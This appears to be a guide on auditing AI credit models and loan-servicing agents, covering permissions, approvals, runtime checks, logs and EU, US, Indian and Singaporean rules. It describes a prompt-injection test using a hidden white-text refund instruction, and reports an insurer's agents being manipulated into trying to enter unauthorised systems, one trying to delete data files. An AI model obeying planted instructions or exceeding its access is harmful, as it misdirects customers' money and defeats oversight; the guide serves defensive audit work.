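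A lender can detect an update to a scoring model by resubmitting stored cases and checking for different outcomes. A language model's answers can vary even without an update, so the lender has to mark them right or wrong and compare the totals between runs.

Suppose the model answers 92% of 200 test questions correctly in March and 89% in April. The standard error of the difference could be as high as 2.9 percentage points, so the three-point drop could easily be chance. If the lender asks each question five times in both months, the standard error is at most 1.3 points, and the same drop is unlikely to be chance. Repeats are more useful here than in estimating an error rate for all borrowers, because the lender is comparing two versions on the same questions.

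The FSB points out that returning to the old version may be impossible. GFMA (2026), a global trade association for financial firms, asked the FSB to encourage vendors to disclose material changes promptly.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance, a firm whose vendor discloses too little must identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by restricting how it uses the model, according to DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026). The example lender could limit its agent to looking up accounts and drafting replies until the new version has passed the tests.

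### Permissions and complete runs

The auditor should list everything the agent is technically able to do and ask which of its tasks needs each permission. The FSB recommends **least privilege**, which means giving an agent only the access its tasks require.

Suppose the lender's developers gave the agent a loan officer's login to save time. The agent needs to read accounts, change payment dates and refund small fees. But the login also allows it to close complaints and change which bank account receives a loan. The auditor should recommend removing both permissions even if the agent has never used them.

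Instructing an agent to "never change bank details" is much weaker protection than not giving it permission to change them. An attacker can hide contrary instructions in an email or attachment (prompt injection), and the agent may follow them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report, published in October. A large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

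The lender's auditor can run a similar test on a copy of the agent with invented borrowers. The auditor adds an instruction in white text to refund $900 to a document, attaches the document to a request, and checks whether the refund goes through. Ideally, the payment software blocks the refund even if the agent tries to issue it.

The permissions show what the agent could do, and the log shows what it did. Suppose the electrician did get his loan in the end. In October he asks to pay half an instalment because a customer has paid him late. These are the main steps of the run:

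| What the agent did | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Read the electrician's email | Correct |
| Opened his account | Correct account |
| Looked up the policy on reduced payments | Used last year's version, which the lender has replaced |
| Calculated a new schedule | Correct under the old policy, with a $35 fee that the new one abolished |
| Changed the direct debit | Matches the schedule |
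| Wrote to confirm the change | Matches the direct debit |

An auditor who saw only the letter and the direct debit would find nothing wrong, so auditors should sample complete runs at random rather than single actions. They may also find in the log that the agent opened 40 other borrowers' accounts to answer one request. The FSB treats access beyond what a task requires as a possible sign of misuse, or of an agent acting outside its task.

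Many agents also write down their reasoning, and the FSB suggests that firms may want to document it at each decision point. The written reasoning helps an auditor decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence than the record of what the agent opened and changed. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' step-by-step explanations can leave out what swayed the answer.

### Which actions need approval first

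The FSB's June report suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment. Value is a sensible first criterion, but some of the most harmful things the lender's agent could do involve no payment, so the lender should also consider whether it can undo an action and how the action affects the borrower.

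| Action | Can the lender undo it? | Effect on the borrower | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a balance | Yes, with a correction | Usually small | Sample later |
| Move a payment date by a week | Yes | Small | Sample later |
| Refund a fee of up to $50 | Yes, but it's rarely worth the trouble | Favourable | Sample later, within a daily limit |
| Refuse a request for lower payments | Yes, but the borrower may miss a payment first | Large | One approval first |
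| Report a default to a credit bureau | Slowly | Large | One approval first |
| Change the account that receives a loan | Not after the money has gone | Large | One approval first, after a call to the borrower |
| Pay out a loan of $8,000 | Rarely | Large | Two approvals first |
| Delete account records | Perhaps not | Large | No permission to do it |

A rough calculation can help the lender set the value limit. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a four-minute check costs $2.67. If the agent gets 1% of these actions wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, the lender pays for about 143 checks to stop one wrong action. The checks pay for themselves only if a wrong action costs the lender more than about $381. The formula counts only the lender's own money, so the lender shouldn't apply it to requests for lower payments, where a wrong refusal may cost the borrower a great deal and the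 lender nothing.

An agent needs a limit on its daily total as well as on each action. Without a daily limit, an agent that misreads the fee policy could make 500 refunds of $50 in a day, a total of $25,000, without needing approval. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop it after 20 refunds.

The auditor matches each approval with the action it covers and compares the time, the amount and the borrower. The time matters because an approval protects nobody if the agent has already acted. For example, a team leader might have approved an $80 refund at 10:04, when the agent had already paid out $800 at 10:03. The auditor also checks that the agent has no login that would let it approve its own actions. If one person approved 50 actions in three minutes, they probably didn't review them properly, even if each approval came before the action.

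Waiting for approval can do harm. If the electrician's payment is due on Saturday and nobody reviews his request until Monday, his bank may charge him for a failed payment. The lender could let the agent postpone the payment while the request waits, since a postponement is easy to undo.

### What the checking costs

Checking all 500 actions at four minutes each takes 33 staff hours a day, or full-time work for more than four people. Checking only the riskiest tenth takes 3.3 hours. The table compares both options with doing the work by hand, assuming that staff need ten minutes to do each action themselves. It uses invented prices of $40 an hour for staff and ten cents an action for running the agent.

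| Arrangement | Staff hours a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do everything by hand | 83 | $3,333 |
| Agent acts, staff check every action | 33 | $1,383 |
| Agent acts, staff check the riskiest tenth | 3.3 | $183 |

Staff time makes up 96% of the running cost if staff check every action, and 73% if they check a tenth of them. But even full checking costs less than half as much as doing the work by hand, so the lender can afford to check every action for the first few weeks and cut back once it has evidence that the agent is reliable.

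After that, reviewers should still read some complete runs chosen at random. Reading four a day, at 15 minutes each, would bring the total to 4.3 hours. In a month of 21 working days they would read 84 runs, and if they found no errors, the lender could claim that fewer than about 3.5% of runs were faulty. To claim a rate below 1%, they would need to read 299 runs without finding an error, which would take 15 weeks. These reviews also test the lender's choice of which actions are risky. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in actions that nobody had to approve, the lender needs to change its criteria for approval.

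The consultancy McKinsey expects one bank employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. That would leave 16 to 24 minutes per agent in an eight-hour day, enough for four to six checks. If every agent were as busy as the lender's, the employee would check about 1% of what the agents did.

GFMA asked the FSB to avoid wording that might seem to always require human oversight. It argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls and alerts may work well and be easier to sustain than manual steps that add nothing. GFMA's members have a financial interest in this argument because they would pay for the manual steps. The argument is still reasonable for a tool that drafts internal memos, but it is much weaker for an agent that can refuse a borrower's request for lower payments.

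### Checking actions while the agent runs

Software can check every action by an AI agent before the action takes effect. On 3 July 2026, MAS published a proposal for such checks, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial and technology companies. "Runtime" means while the system is working. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that MAS proposed the checks because agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene.

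SAFR covers what an agent is authorised to do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before the agent takes it, and what records the firm keeps. It is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). A Singaporean lender that does not follow SAFR therefore breaks no rule, but MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk still apply.

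At the example lender, the agent might propose to refund the electrician $35. Under such a system, before the refund reaches the payment system, a separate program would check that the agent has permission to make refunds, that the amount is below $50, that the day's refunds are below $1,000, and that the account belongs to the person who wrote in. If the refund passes all four checks, it goes ahead. If the amount is too high, the program holds the refund for a person to approve. If the account is someone else's, the program blocks it.

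A program with fixed rules is much easier to audit than the agent, because it gives the same answer every time. The auditor can send it 3,000 proposed actions that it should stop. If it stops them all, and they are a fair sample of the forbidden actions it will meet, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would get through. But the program can only apply the rules it has. It would have approved the electrician's new payment schedule, because nothing about the direct debit showed that the agent had used an old policy.

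### Detailed rules now or later

No authority discussed here has yet set detailed, binding rules for auditing agents. The FSB added material on agents to its final report after the consultation, but DIGIT reports that all 12 practices the report recommends are voluntary. In the United States, SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies that issued it, announced in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies would publish a request for information on banks' use of both "in the near future". A later OCC report still described the request as planned, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. A request for information would not set requirements.

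One reason to wait before making rules is that nobody yet knows how best to test an agent. A rule that required a particular test could force banks to keep using it after better ones appeared. Rules that differ between countries would also burden international banks. GFMA reports that its members already struggle with inconsistent rules and definitions, and it wants firms to be free to use their existing controls.

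But banks are already using agents, and their existing duties to customers apply whether or not a guideline mentions AI. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must address the risks even though American agencies have avoided the subject. Without a common standard, a cautious bank bears costs that a careless competitor does not.

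Certavixx Technologies suggests basing rules on what a firm allows a system to do, not on what kind of technology it is. Otherwise a firm could escape controls on agents by calling its agent a "workflow tool". The company also wants a short list of failings that no strength elsewhere can make up for:

- unrestricted access to customers' money
- no limit on the tools a system can use
- no tamper-proof record of what it did
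- an emergency stop that nobody has tested.

The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance applied duties such as validation and approval to models, and asked firms to assess risk across the whole enterprise, according to Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026). An agent is more than a model but less than an enterprise, because it combines a model with instructions, tools, permissions and the people who approve its actions. A lender could therefore validate the language model thoroughly and never examine the login that lets the agent change bank details. The final guidance of December 2026 keeps independent validation, so an Indian lender should apply it to the whole agent and record the agent as a single inventory entry.

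Regulators have good reason to leave test methods and pass marks open for now, but much less reason to delay rules on permissions, approvals and records, because those rules don't depend on how the model works. For example, a bank would need two people to approve a large payment whether the proposal came from a language model or some later technology.

The example lender's board doesn't have to wait for either. It can adopt the permissions and approvals now and set every number in them, such as the $50 refund limit, to expire in six months. Before renewing a number, the board would have to review what the agent had done while it was in force.

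## The records an audit needs and the records it leaves

An auditor may ask in November why the example lender refused the self-employed electrician's first application in March. By then, the loan officer will have handled about 800 other files and the lender may have replaced the model, so the auditor will have to rely on records.

| Record | Contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **System file** | The system's purpose, its data, test results, known limits, and every version with its date and the reason for the change | Lending manager, with reports from the validators |
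| **Decision log** | For each application, the inputs, model version, output, reviewer, any override and the reason for it | Software |
| **Audit file** | The audit's scope, sample, tests and findings, the lending department's responses, and deadlines | Internal audit |

Lending staff should be able to read the decision log but not edit it, because otherwise the department under audit could change the evidence about its own work.

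### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act describes the system file in detail and the log briefly, and it doesn't require an audit file. Orrick notes that the amending law of July 2026 made other changes besides postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027. A lender should therefore take the exact wording from the consolidated text.

Annex IV, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider's technical documentation for a high-risk system to cover the intended purpose, the current version and its relation to earlier ones, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin of the training data, and how the developers selected and cleaned that data. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The provider must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it will assess, so one overall AUC would not be enough. The validators' warning about self-employed applicants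 belongs in this part of the documentation.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (Whitenack, 2026, *EU AI Act compliance audit log*).

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender has to decide what its credit log should contain.

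Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Six months is much too short a time for the example lender to keep its logs. By the time of a yearly audit, it would have deleted the records of about 48,000 of the year's 96,000 automatic decisions. It would also have deleted each entry before it could know whether the borrower defaulted within a year. Keeping logs for only six months might not comply with the Act either, because the period has to suit the system's purpose.

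If a vendor runs the system on its own computers, the lender may not control the logs. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* recommends a contract that gives the deployer access to the logs, the right to keep them, and a way to export them if the relationship ends. Lenders could easily overlook the export clause, and without it they could lose years of evidence when they change vendors.

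Under Articles 18, 19 and 26, financial firms that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the technical documentation and logs as part of the files they already maintain under financial services law. A bank must therefore keep these records but doesn't need a separate AI archive for them. Article 26(5) is more lenient about monitoring, because a bank that complies with its governance rules counts as having met the basic duty to monitor the system.

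These provisions do not specify which retention period applies if financial law sets a different one. Applying the longer period is safest. According to Agent Liability EU, the period for investment firms' records of orders and transactions is five years. A lender without a banking licence should check whether the governance rules apply to it before relying on these provisions.

### The fundamental rights assessment

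Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. Most private companies are exempt unless they provide public services, but the duty does apply to firms that use AI to score individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts, which the example lender might complete as follows:

- **The process:** deciding applications for personal loans.
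- **Period and frequency:** continuous use, for 10,000 applications a month.
- **People affected:** all applicants, with separate entries for groups A and B and for the self-employed.
- **Risks of harm:** wrongful refusals, and loans that borrowers can't afford.
- **Human oversight:** 20 loan officers decide 2,000 referred cases a month.
- **Measures if the harm occurs:** a complaints procedure, new decisions for the people affected, and a named person in charge.

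The lender must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when any of these facts changes. It doesn't have to repeat work it has already done for a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Agent Liability EU's *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance* says firms can combine the two assessments in one document.

An auditor can test the assessment like any other description of the system. For example, if the lender lists the 20 officers as a safeguard, the decision log should show that they open the applicants' documents.

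### Rules in Singapore and the United States

MAS's draft guidelines proposed that each inventory entry link to the system's documentation. According to Mondaq, they also proposed that firms keep records of human interventions, and development files detailed enough for an independent reviewer or auditor to understand the work and potentially replicate it. The final guidelines may differ in detail. Judging by the timetable in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, firms should have the inventory ready by October 2027 and the development files probably a year later.

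MAS's earlier review of banks' practices, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), lists further fields that banks record in their inventories, including the countries where the bank may use the system, approvals, use of personal data, and waivers from the bank's normal policy. For third-party AI, a bank may also record the provider and the model version. The waiver field would be useful to the example lender if it had to use a replacement model before validation was complete. An auditor could then list every waiver past its end date.

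In the United States, SR 26-2's paragraph on documentation is two sentences long. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call for "adequate" documentation and give examples of its use, such as keeping operations going and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. Elsewhere they mention documenting a model's design and any adjustments a bank makes to a vendor's model. The 2011 guidance was more demanding, calling for enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. That is still a good standard for a lender to adopt, because a new auditor will be unfamiliar with the model.

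Regulation B also generally requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice of their decision for 25 months after they notify the applicant.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require securities brokers to keep ledgers for six years, and order records and business communications for three. The rules were not written for AI, but a broker has to keep an email to a client about its business even if a language model drafted it. Since a 2022 amendment, a broker can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that preserves every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible. These rules do not apply to the example lender, but the second option would suit its system file, which staff have to update.

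### A log entry for one refused loan

The lender's entry for the electrician's first application might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | 26-03-04417, received 9 March 2026 |
| Inputs | Self-employed; income $38,000; income "variable"; loan requested $12,000; no missed payments in 24 months; 31 other values stored with this entry |
| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; fixed rules 7; credit policy of 1 January 2026 |
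| Output | Score 548, with 560 needed for approval; recommends refusal |
| Main reasons from the model | Variable income; size of the loan |
| Warnings shown to the reviewer | None |
| Reviewer | Officer 14 |
| Time | Opened 11 March, 16:46:10; decided 16:47:00 |
| Documents opened | None |
| Decision | Refused; no override |
| Reviewer's reason | "Agree with score" |
| Letter | Sent 12 March, with the two reasons above |

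The entry shows that the officer decided in 50 seconds without opening the accounts, and that the software displayed no warning about self-employed applicants. It doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong. Without the fields for time, documents and warnings, the auditor would see only that a person had reviewed the application and agreed with the AI.

The log should contain the values the model received, not a link to the customer's current record. Suppose the electrician applied again in June with an income of $44,000. A link would then lead to the June figure, and the auditor could not explain the score from March.

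For the 8,000 applications that the AI decides alone, the reviewer field should contain "none", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to record the officer.

### One audit finding

The electrician's file leads the auditors to look for similar cases. Suppose that from January to June 2026 the officers refused 660 self-employed applicants on the AI's recommendation, and the auditors read a random sample of 60 of their files.

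| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 2026-07, issued 20 November 2026: loan officers do not see the validators' warning about self-employed applicants |
| Severity | High, because applicants have lost access to credit and others still may |
| Evidence | The warning appeared in none of the 60 cases. In 41, the officer opened no bank statement. The auditors judged 18 refusals contrary to credit policy |
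| Likely extent | About 200 of the 660 refusals, with a plausible range of 130 to 280 |
| Cause | The warning is in the system file, but nobody was responsible for passing it on |
| Action | Display the warning by 15 December 2026. Re-examine all 660 refusals and offer new decisions by 28 February 2027 |
| Owner | Head of lending |
| Response | Accepted, 24 November 2026 |
| Condition for closing | Internal audit checks 60 new cases in March 2027 and finds the warning in all of them |

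The range is a 95% Wilson interval for 18 errors in 60 cases. Re-examining the 660 files at half an hour each would take 330 hours, so the deadline for that work is later than the one for the warning.

The audit file should also contain the 60 application numbers and how the auditors drew them, so that another auditor can repeat the work. If the auditors had written only "officers are not always aware of model limitations", the head of lending could have closed the finding by emailing the officers.

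### The reconstruction test

The quickest way to test the lender's records is to try to reproduce old decisions from them. The auditor picks 25 past applications at random and gives the lender two working days. For each one, staff retrieve the stored inputs, run them through the model version named in the log, apply the fixed rules in force at the time, and compare the result with the original score and outcome. They then produce the officer's reason and the letter. They may not rely on memory or the customer's current data.

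| What goes wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The log has no entry for the application | The software drops some cases, such as incomplete applications |
| Nobody can run the old version | The lender or its vendor deleted it |
| The score is different | Someone overwrote an input, or the log names the wrong version |
| The score matches but the outcome does not | An unlogged rule or an employee changed the decision |
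| The letter gives a reason that is not in the log | Someone chose the reason separately |

The test also shows whether staff can find the records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Staff also shouldn't fill gaps by piecing together a history after the auditor asks for it. RegTech Analyst's *What the EU AI Act means for your recording estate* argues that a firm can't defensibly explain what its AI concluded from a recording if it reconstructs the recording's chain of custody from spreadsheets after a regulator asks.

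Twenty-five cases are enough to reveal a widespread fault. If the lender can't reproduce 10% of its decisions, the chance that it reproduces all 25 in the sample is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If it can't reproduce 2%, the chance is 60%, so a perfect result doesn't rule out occasional failures. The auditor can add a few cases from the days around model updates, when records are most likely to be wrong.

A failure is most useful if the auditor traces its cause. If three of the 25 cases fail and all date from the same week in June, software can check every decision from that week and count how many have the same fault. The lender can no longer reliably explain the affected decisions to applicants who complain or to a court.

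A language model may not produce the same summary twice, so the lender should store the one the officer read, and the auditor should check that text.

A more demanding test is to rebuild the model. Most banks in MAS's review had extended their documentation requirements to support this. They commonly record the training data, the code and software versions, the settings, and the "random seed", the starting number from which the computer generates its random choices during training. If specialists rebuild the model from the file and get different scores, the developers may have used different data from what they described. The lender needs this test only once for each major version, and it will usually have to rely on the vendor for a vendor's model.

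### How complete records can mislead

A file can contain everything the policy requires and still give a false picture. The lending department might, for instance, write a year's monitoring reports in the week before the audit. The auditor should check when staff created and changed each document, and whether emails or minutes from the time mention it. A late report may contain accurate figures, but nobody could have acted on it when the problem arose. Agent Liability EU considers the log of revisions the most valuable document in an enforcement inquiry. If staff have to fill a gap later, they should mark the document as a reconstruction and give the date they wrote it.

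Earnest's menu of refusal reasons allegedly had gaps, but even a complete menu can produce meaningless data if officers always pick the first item. If "insufficient income" is at the top and accounts for 70% of the reasons, the lender can test for this by reversing the order for a month. If the new first item becomes the most common reason, the officers were choosing by position. Asking officers for a sentence in their own words in one case out of ten would give the auditor more useful evidence.

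If a log omits the model version, an auditor may be unable to tell which version made a decision. Comparing the decision's date with the date of the update is not always enough, because vendors often install updates gradually. If an update takes three working days to reach all the computers, either version could have made any of the about 1,140 automatic decisions in that time. An auditor could not compare the two versions on those cases to find out whether the update had harmed group B.

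Auditors close some findings without enough evidence that the problem has been fixed. For example, the head of lending may send a screenshot of a previously missing warning on the officers' screens, and the auditor then marks the finding as closed. The screenshot proves only that the warning appeared once. If internal audit checks 60 new cases and finds the warning in all of them, it can be 95% confident that the warning is missing in fewer than 5% of cases. The audit file should also keep the original due date when someone extends it, because otherwise a finding that is two years late will appear to be on time.

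### How much to keep

Storage is now cheap enough for firms to keep detailed logs. At 20 kilobytes an entry, 120,000 applications a year take up 2.4 gigabytes. Even with five megabytes of payslips and bank statements for each applicant, five years of records would total about three terabytes and fit on one ordinary four-terabyte hard drive.

Privacy is a much stronger reason. That drive would hold the bank statements of 600,000 applicants, including more than 250,000 whom the lender refused and who may never have dealt with the lender again. A thief who copied the drive could do more harm than many faulty models. The GDPR also bars firms from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purposes require.

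But deleting records can also harm people. If the lender deletes the electrician's file after six months and the auditors discover the fault in month eight, the lender can't correct its mistake.

The lender can reduce the conflict by deleting records in stages. It could keep the documents for 25 months, the period set by Regulation B, which also allows time for defaults to appear and for auditors to trace an income figure to a payslip. It would then delete the documents but keep the log entry for five years, the time limit for suing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It would replace the applicant's name with a code and give the key to someone outside the lending department. Coded entries are still personal data under the GDPR, so an EU lender would have to justify the five years separately. Files involved in a complaint, a lawsuit or an open audit finding should stay complete until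 the matter ends.

The same question arises for the system file, where the limit is staff time. Suppose the lender has 40 uses of AI, three of them in the top class, and a full file takes 80 hours to write while a brief one takes four. Writing full files for all 40 would take 3,200 hours, compared with 388 for full files on the top three and brief ones on the rest. Most banks in MAS's review similarly set basic standards for all AI and stricter ones for riskier systems.

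Detailed records are worth the effort for the top class, because nobody can repeat a test from a two-page description. But people who need one fact may never find it among the detail. Many banks in the review use templates, which make files easier to compare but can encourage developers to fill every box with standard phrases. The loan officers needed only one sentence from the validators' report on the scoring model, such as "This model ranks self-employed applicants poorly, so read their accounts before you refuse them." The lender should put sentences like that on the first page of the system file and name the person who has to pass them on.

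## When a system is escalated, restricted or suspended, and how it returns

On 20 November, the auditors gave the head of lending until 15 December to put the validators' warning about self-employed applicants on the officers' screens. From January to June, the officers had refused 110 of these applicants a month on the AI's recommendation, and about 30% of the refusals were wrong. If nothing else changed in those 25 days, they would refuse about 90 more, about 27 of them wrongly. An audit requirement must therefore also specify how the lender can use a faulty system until someone repairs it.

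The mildest response is to monitor the system more closely, for example every week instead of every month. Escalation is stronger because someone with more authority must decide what to do within a set time, while the system keeps running. A restriction limits the system to fewer cases or smaller loans, or requires human approval. Suspension takes the system out of use until it meets stated conditions, and retirement is permanent. For the self-employed applicants, a restriction would have been enough. From 20 November, officers could have decided these cases from the accounts without seeing the AI's recommendation.

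The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance lists similar responses. If a model's risk exceeds what the board is prepared to accept, the firm should act in time, for example by adding controls or by restricting, repairing or retiring the model. It should also report this to the board's risk committee. A retired model stays in the firm's inventory for at least ten years.

The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies mention only repairs for a model whose performance has worsened. The bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. As an overlay, the example lender could add 20 points to the score of every self-employed applicant. This might take an afternoon, but the change would be untested and affect about 1,000 applicants a month, so the lender should first rerun last month's applications with the extra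 points.

### What a trigger has to specify

Suppose the lender's policy is to "consider suspending the model if its performance deteriorates materially". Nobody could ever break this policy, because it contains no measure, no limit and no date. A usable trigger specifies what the lender measures, the threshold, the period covered, who must act, by when, and what that person must do. For example:

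> If group B's approval rate is less than 0.77 times group A's in a calendar month, the head of lending must explain the fall in writing to the head of risk within ten working days.

The policy should also apply the next stronger response automatically if no explanation arrives by the tenth day. Otherwise, the head of lending could keep the system running by not answering. The lender should set its thresholds before it sees the results they apply to, and only the validators should be able to change them, because a manager who dislikes an alarm can usually find a reason to call the threshold too strict.

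A single case is enough to trigger action if a fixed rule refuses an applicant on an unlawful ground, since the rule will treat the next applicant the same way. Missing log entries are also enough, because without them the lender could never explain or correct the affected decisions. Accuracy, drift and approval ratios fluctuate by chance, so a change in them should trigger action only after a statistical test.

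If the officers stop catching the model's errors, the lender is running a riskier system than the one its board approved. This failure of human review is easy to leave off the list because the model itself may not have changed.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and another lender would need different ones.

| Kind | Trigger | Who acts | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Compliance staff confirm that a rule or input is unlawful | Head of lending | Same day | Suspend that part, and have officers decide the affected cases |
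| Event | An intruder can read or change the system | Duty manager | One hour | Suspend |
| Event | The log is missing any automatic decision | Lending manager | Four hours | Hold new decisions until logging works |
| Event | A stored test application gets a different outcome, and nobody can explain it | Validators | Same day | Return to the previous version, or suspend |
| Event | An audit is 30 days late without the audit committee's consent | Head of internal audit | Five working days | Escalate to the committee |
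| Statistic | The AI approves 30 applications in a row | Software | At once | Suspend, and call the duty manager |
| Statistic | Approval ratio below 0.77 in one month | Head of lending | Ten working days | Explain in writing, and measure weekly |
| Statistic | Approval ratio below 0.77 two months running, or below 0.745 once | Head of risk | Two working days | Restrict: officers decide all cases near the cut-off |
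| Statistic | Defaults in the highest risk band 25% above prediction over 12 months | Head of risk | Five working days | Restrict: lower the maximum loan |
| Human review | Officers catch fewer than 60 of the last 100 planted errors | Head of lending | Ten working days | Restrict: a second officer checks every refusal |
| Human review | Officers open no documents in more than 5% of a month's refusals | Lending manager | Five working days | Escalate to the head of lending, and reopen those cases |

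Only one trigger in the table, 30 approvals in a row, stops the system without a person's decision. The AI normally approves about 57% of the applications it decides alone, so a run that long would happen by chance about once in 500 years. The lender can safely let software act on evidence that strong. The other triggers can wait for a manager's judgement because a short delay does limited harm. The AI makes about 267 decisions a day, so if 2% of them are wrong, waiting a day affects about five people.

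### False alarms

Suppose the lender checks ten measures each month, and each measure has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold at any check when nothing is wrong. If the year's 120 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

Real measures often move together, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If all ten always crossed their thresholds in the same months, that chance would be 11%. But a lender that calculates each measure separately for five types of applicant runs 600 tests a year and should expect about six false alarms. Suspending the system at every alarm would cause applicants long delays for no reason, and staff who learn that most alarms are false will stop reading them.

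A badly placed threshold can be even worse. Suppose the lender has switched to the model without postcodes, which had an approval ratio of 0.81. With 10,000 applicants, chance typically moves the monthly ratio by about 0.017. If the lender set its threshold at the familiar 0.80, the ratio would fall below it in more than a quarter of months without any change in the model. At 0.77, this would happen in about 1% of months, and at 0.745 in about 0.01%. These thresholds detect a change in the ratio, so the board has to decide separately whether 0.81 is acceptable.

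The lender can reduce false alarms by waiting for two breaches in a row or by adding a second, stricter threshold. In the table, a moderate fault lowers the ratio from 0.81 to about 0.76, and a large one lowers it to about 0.72. The delay runs from the start of the fault to the monthly report that leads to a restriction.

| Restrict the system after | Chance of a false alarm in a year, with ten measures | Average delay, moderate fault | Average delay, large fault |
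|---|---|---|---|
| One breach of the first threshold | 70% | 1.3 months | 1.0 months |
| Two breaches of the first threshold in a row | About 1% | 3.1 months | 2.0 months |
| One breach of the stricter threshold | About 1% | 4.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Either of the last two | About 2% | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |

Waiting for two breaches adds nearly two months rather than one for a moderate fault, because such a fault pushes the ratio below 0.77 in only about three months out of four, and one good month resets the count. The stricter threshold is much better for large faults and worse for moderate ones.

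The example lender should use both rules together. For a moderate fault, this delays restriction by about 1.1 months compared with restricting the system after the first breach. If the fault wrongs 160 applicants a month, the delay affects about 180 more people. The lender can recover some of this time by investigating from the first breach, which is why the head of lending has to explain even a single month below 0.77.

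### What the law requires when a system goes wrong

Under Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, a lender will have to suspend a high-risk system it deploys when it has reason to consider that the system, even if used according to its instructions, may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives no numerical threshold, so an authority might look at the lender's own. A lender that recorded a ratio of 0.70 for three months and did nothing would find it hard to argue that it had no reason for concern.

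| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and tell the provider and the authority | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident | 15 days at most in ordinary cases |
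| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Most regulated financial firms | Report a major technology incident | Normally within 24 hours |

The European Commission's *Article 20* also requires a provider to inform deployers of the correction. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. A lender that built its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

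**Special terms for financial firms.** Article 26(5) treats banks that follow EU governance rules as meeting the duty to monitor, but they must still suspend a risky system and report it.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In a second concession, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules need to report only breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples from finance.

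If a deployer discovers a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the deployer takes over when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A lender that buys its model should therefore keep the vendor's emergency contact details with its own reporting forms.

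The high-risk duties for credit scoring have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, apparently because the amending law did not postpone the chapter containing that article. A European lender that built its own model should assume that the reporting duty already applies.

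**Early notice under DORA.** A financial firm covered by DORA must send its first notice of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one about a month later. DORA mainly concerns failures of computer systems, such as an outage or a break-in. A model that has no technical fault but refuses too many people from group B may not count as a technology incident, but it could be a serious incident under the AI Act. The lender's incident plan should therefore cover both kinds of incident and name the person who sends each notice.

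### Stop controls in trading

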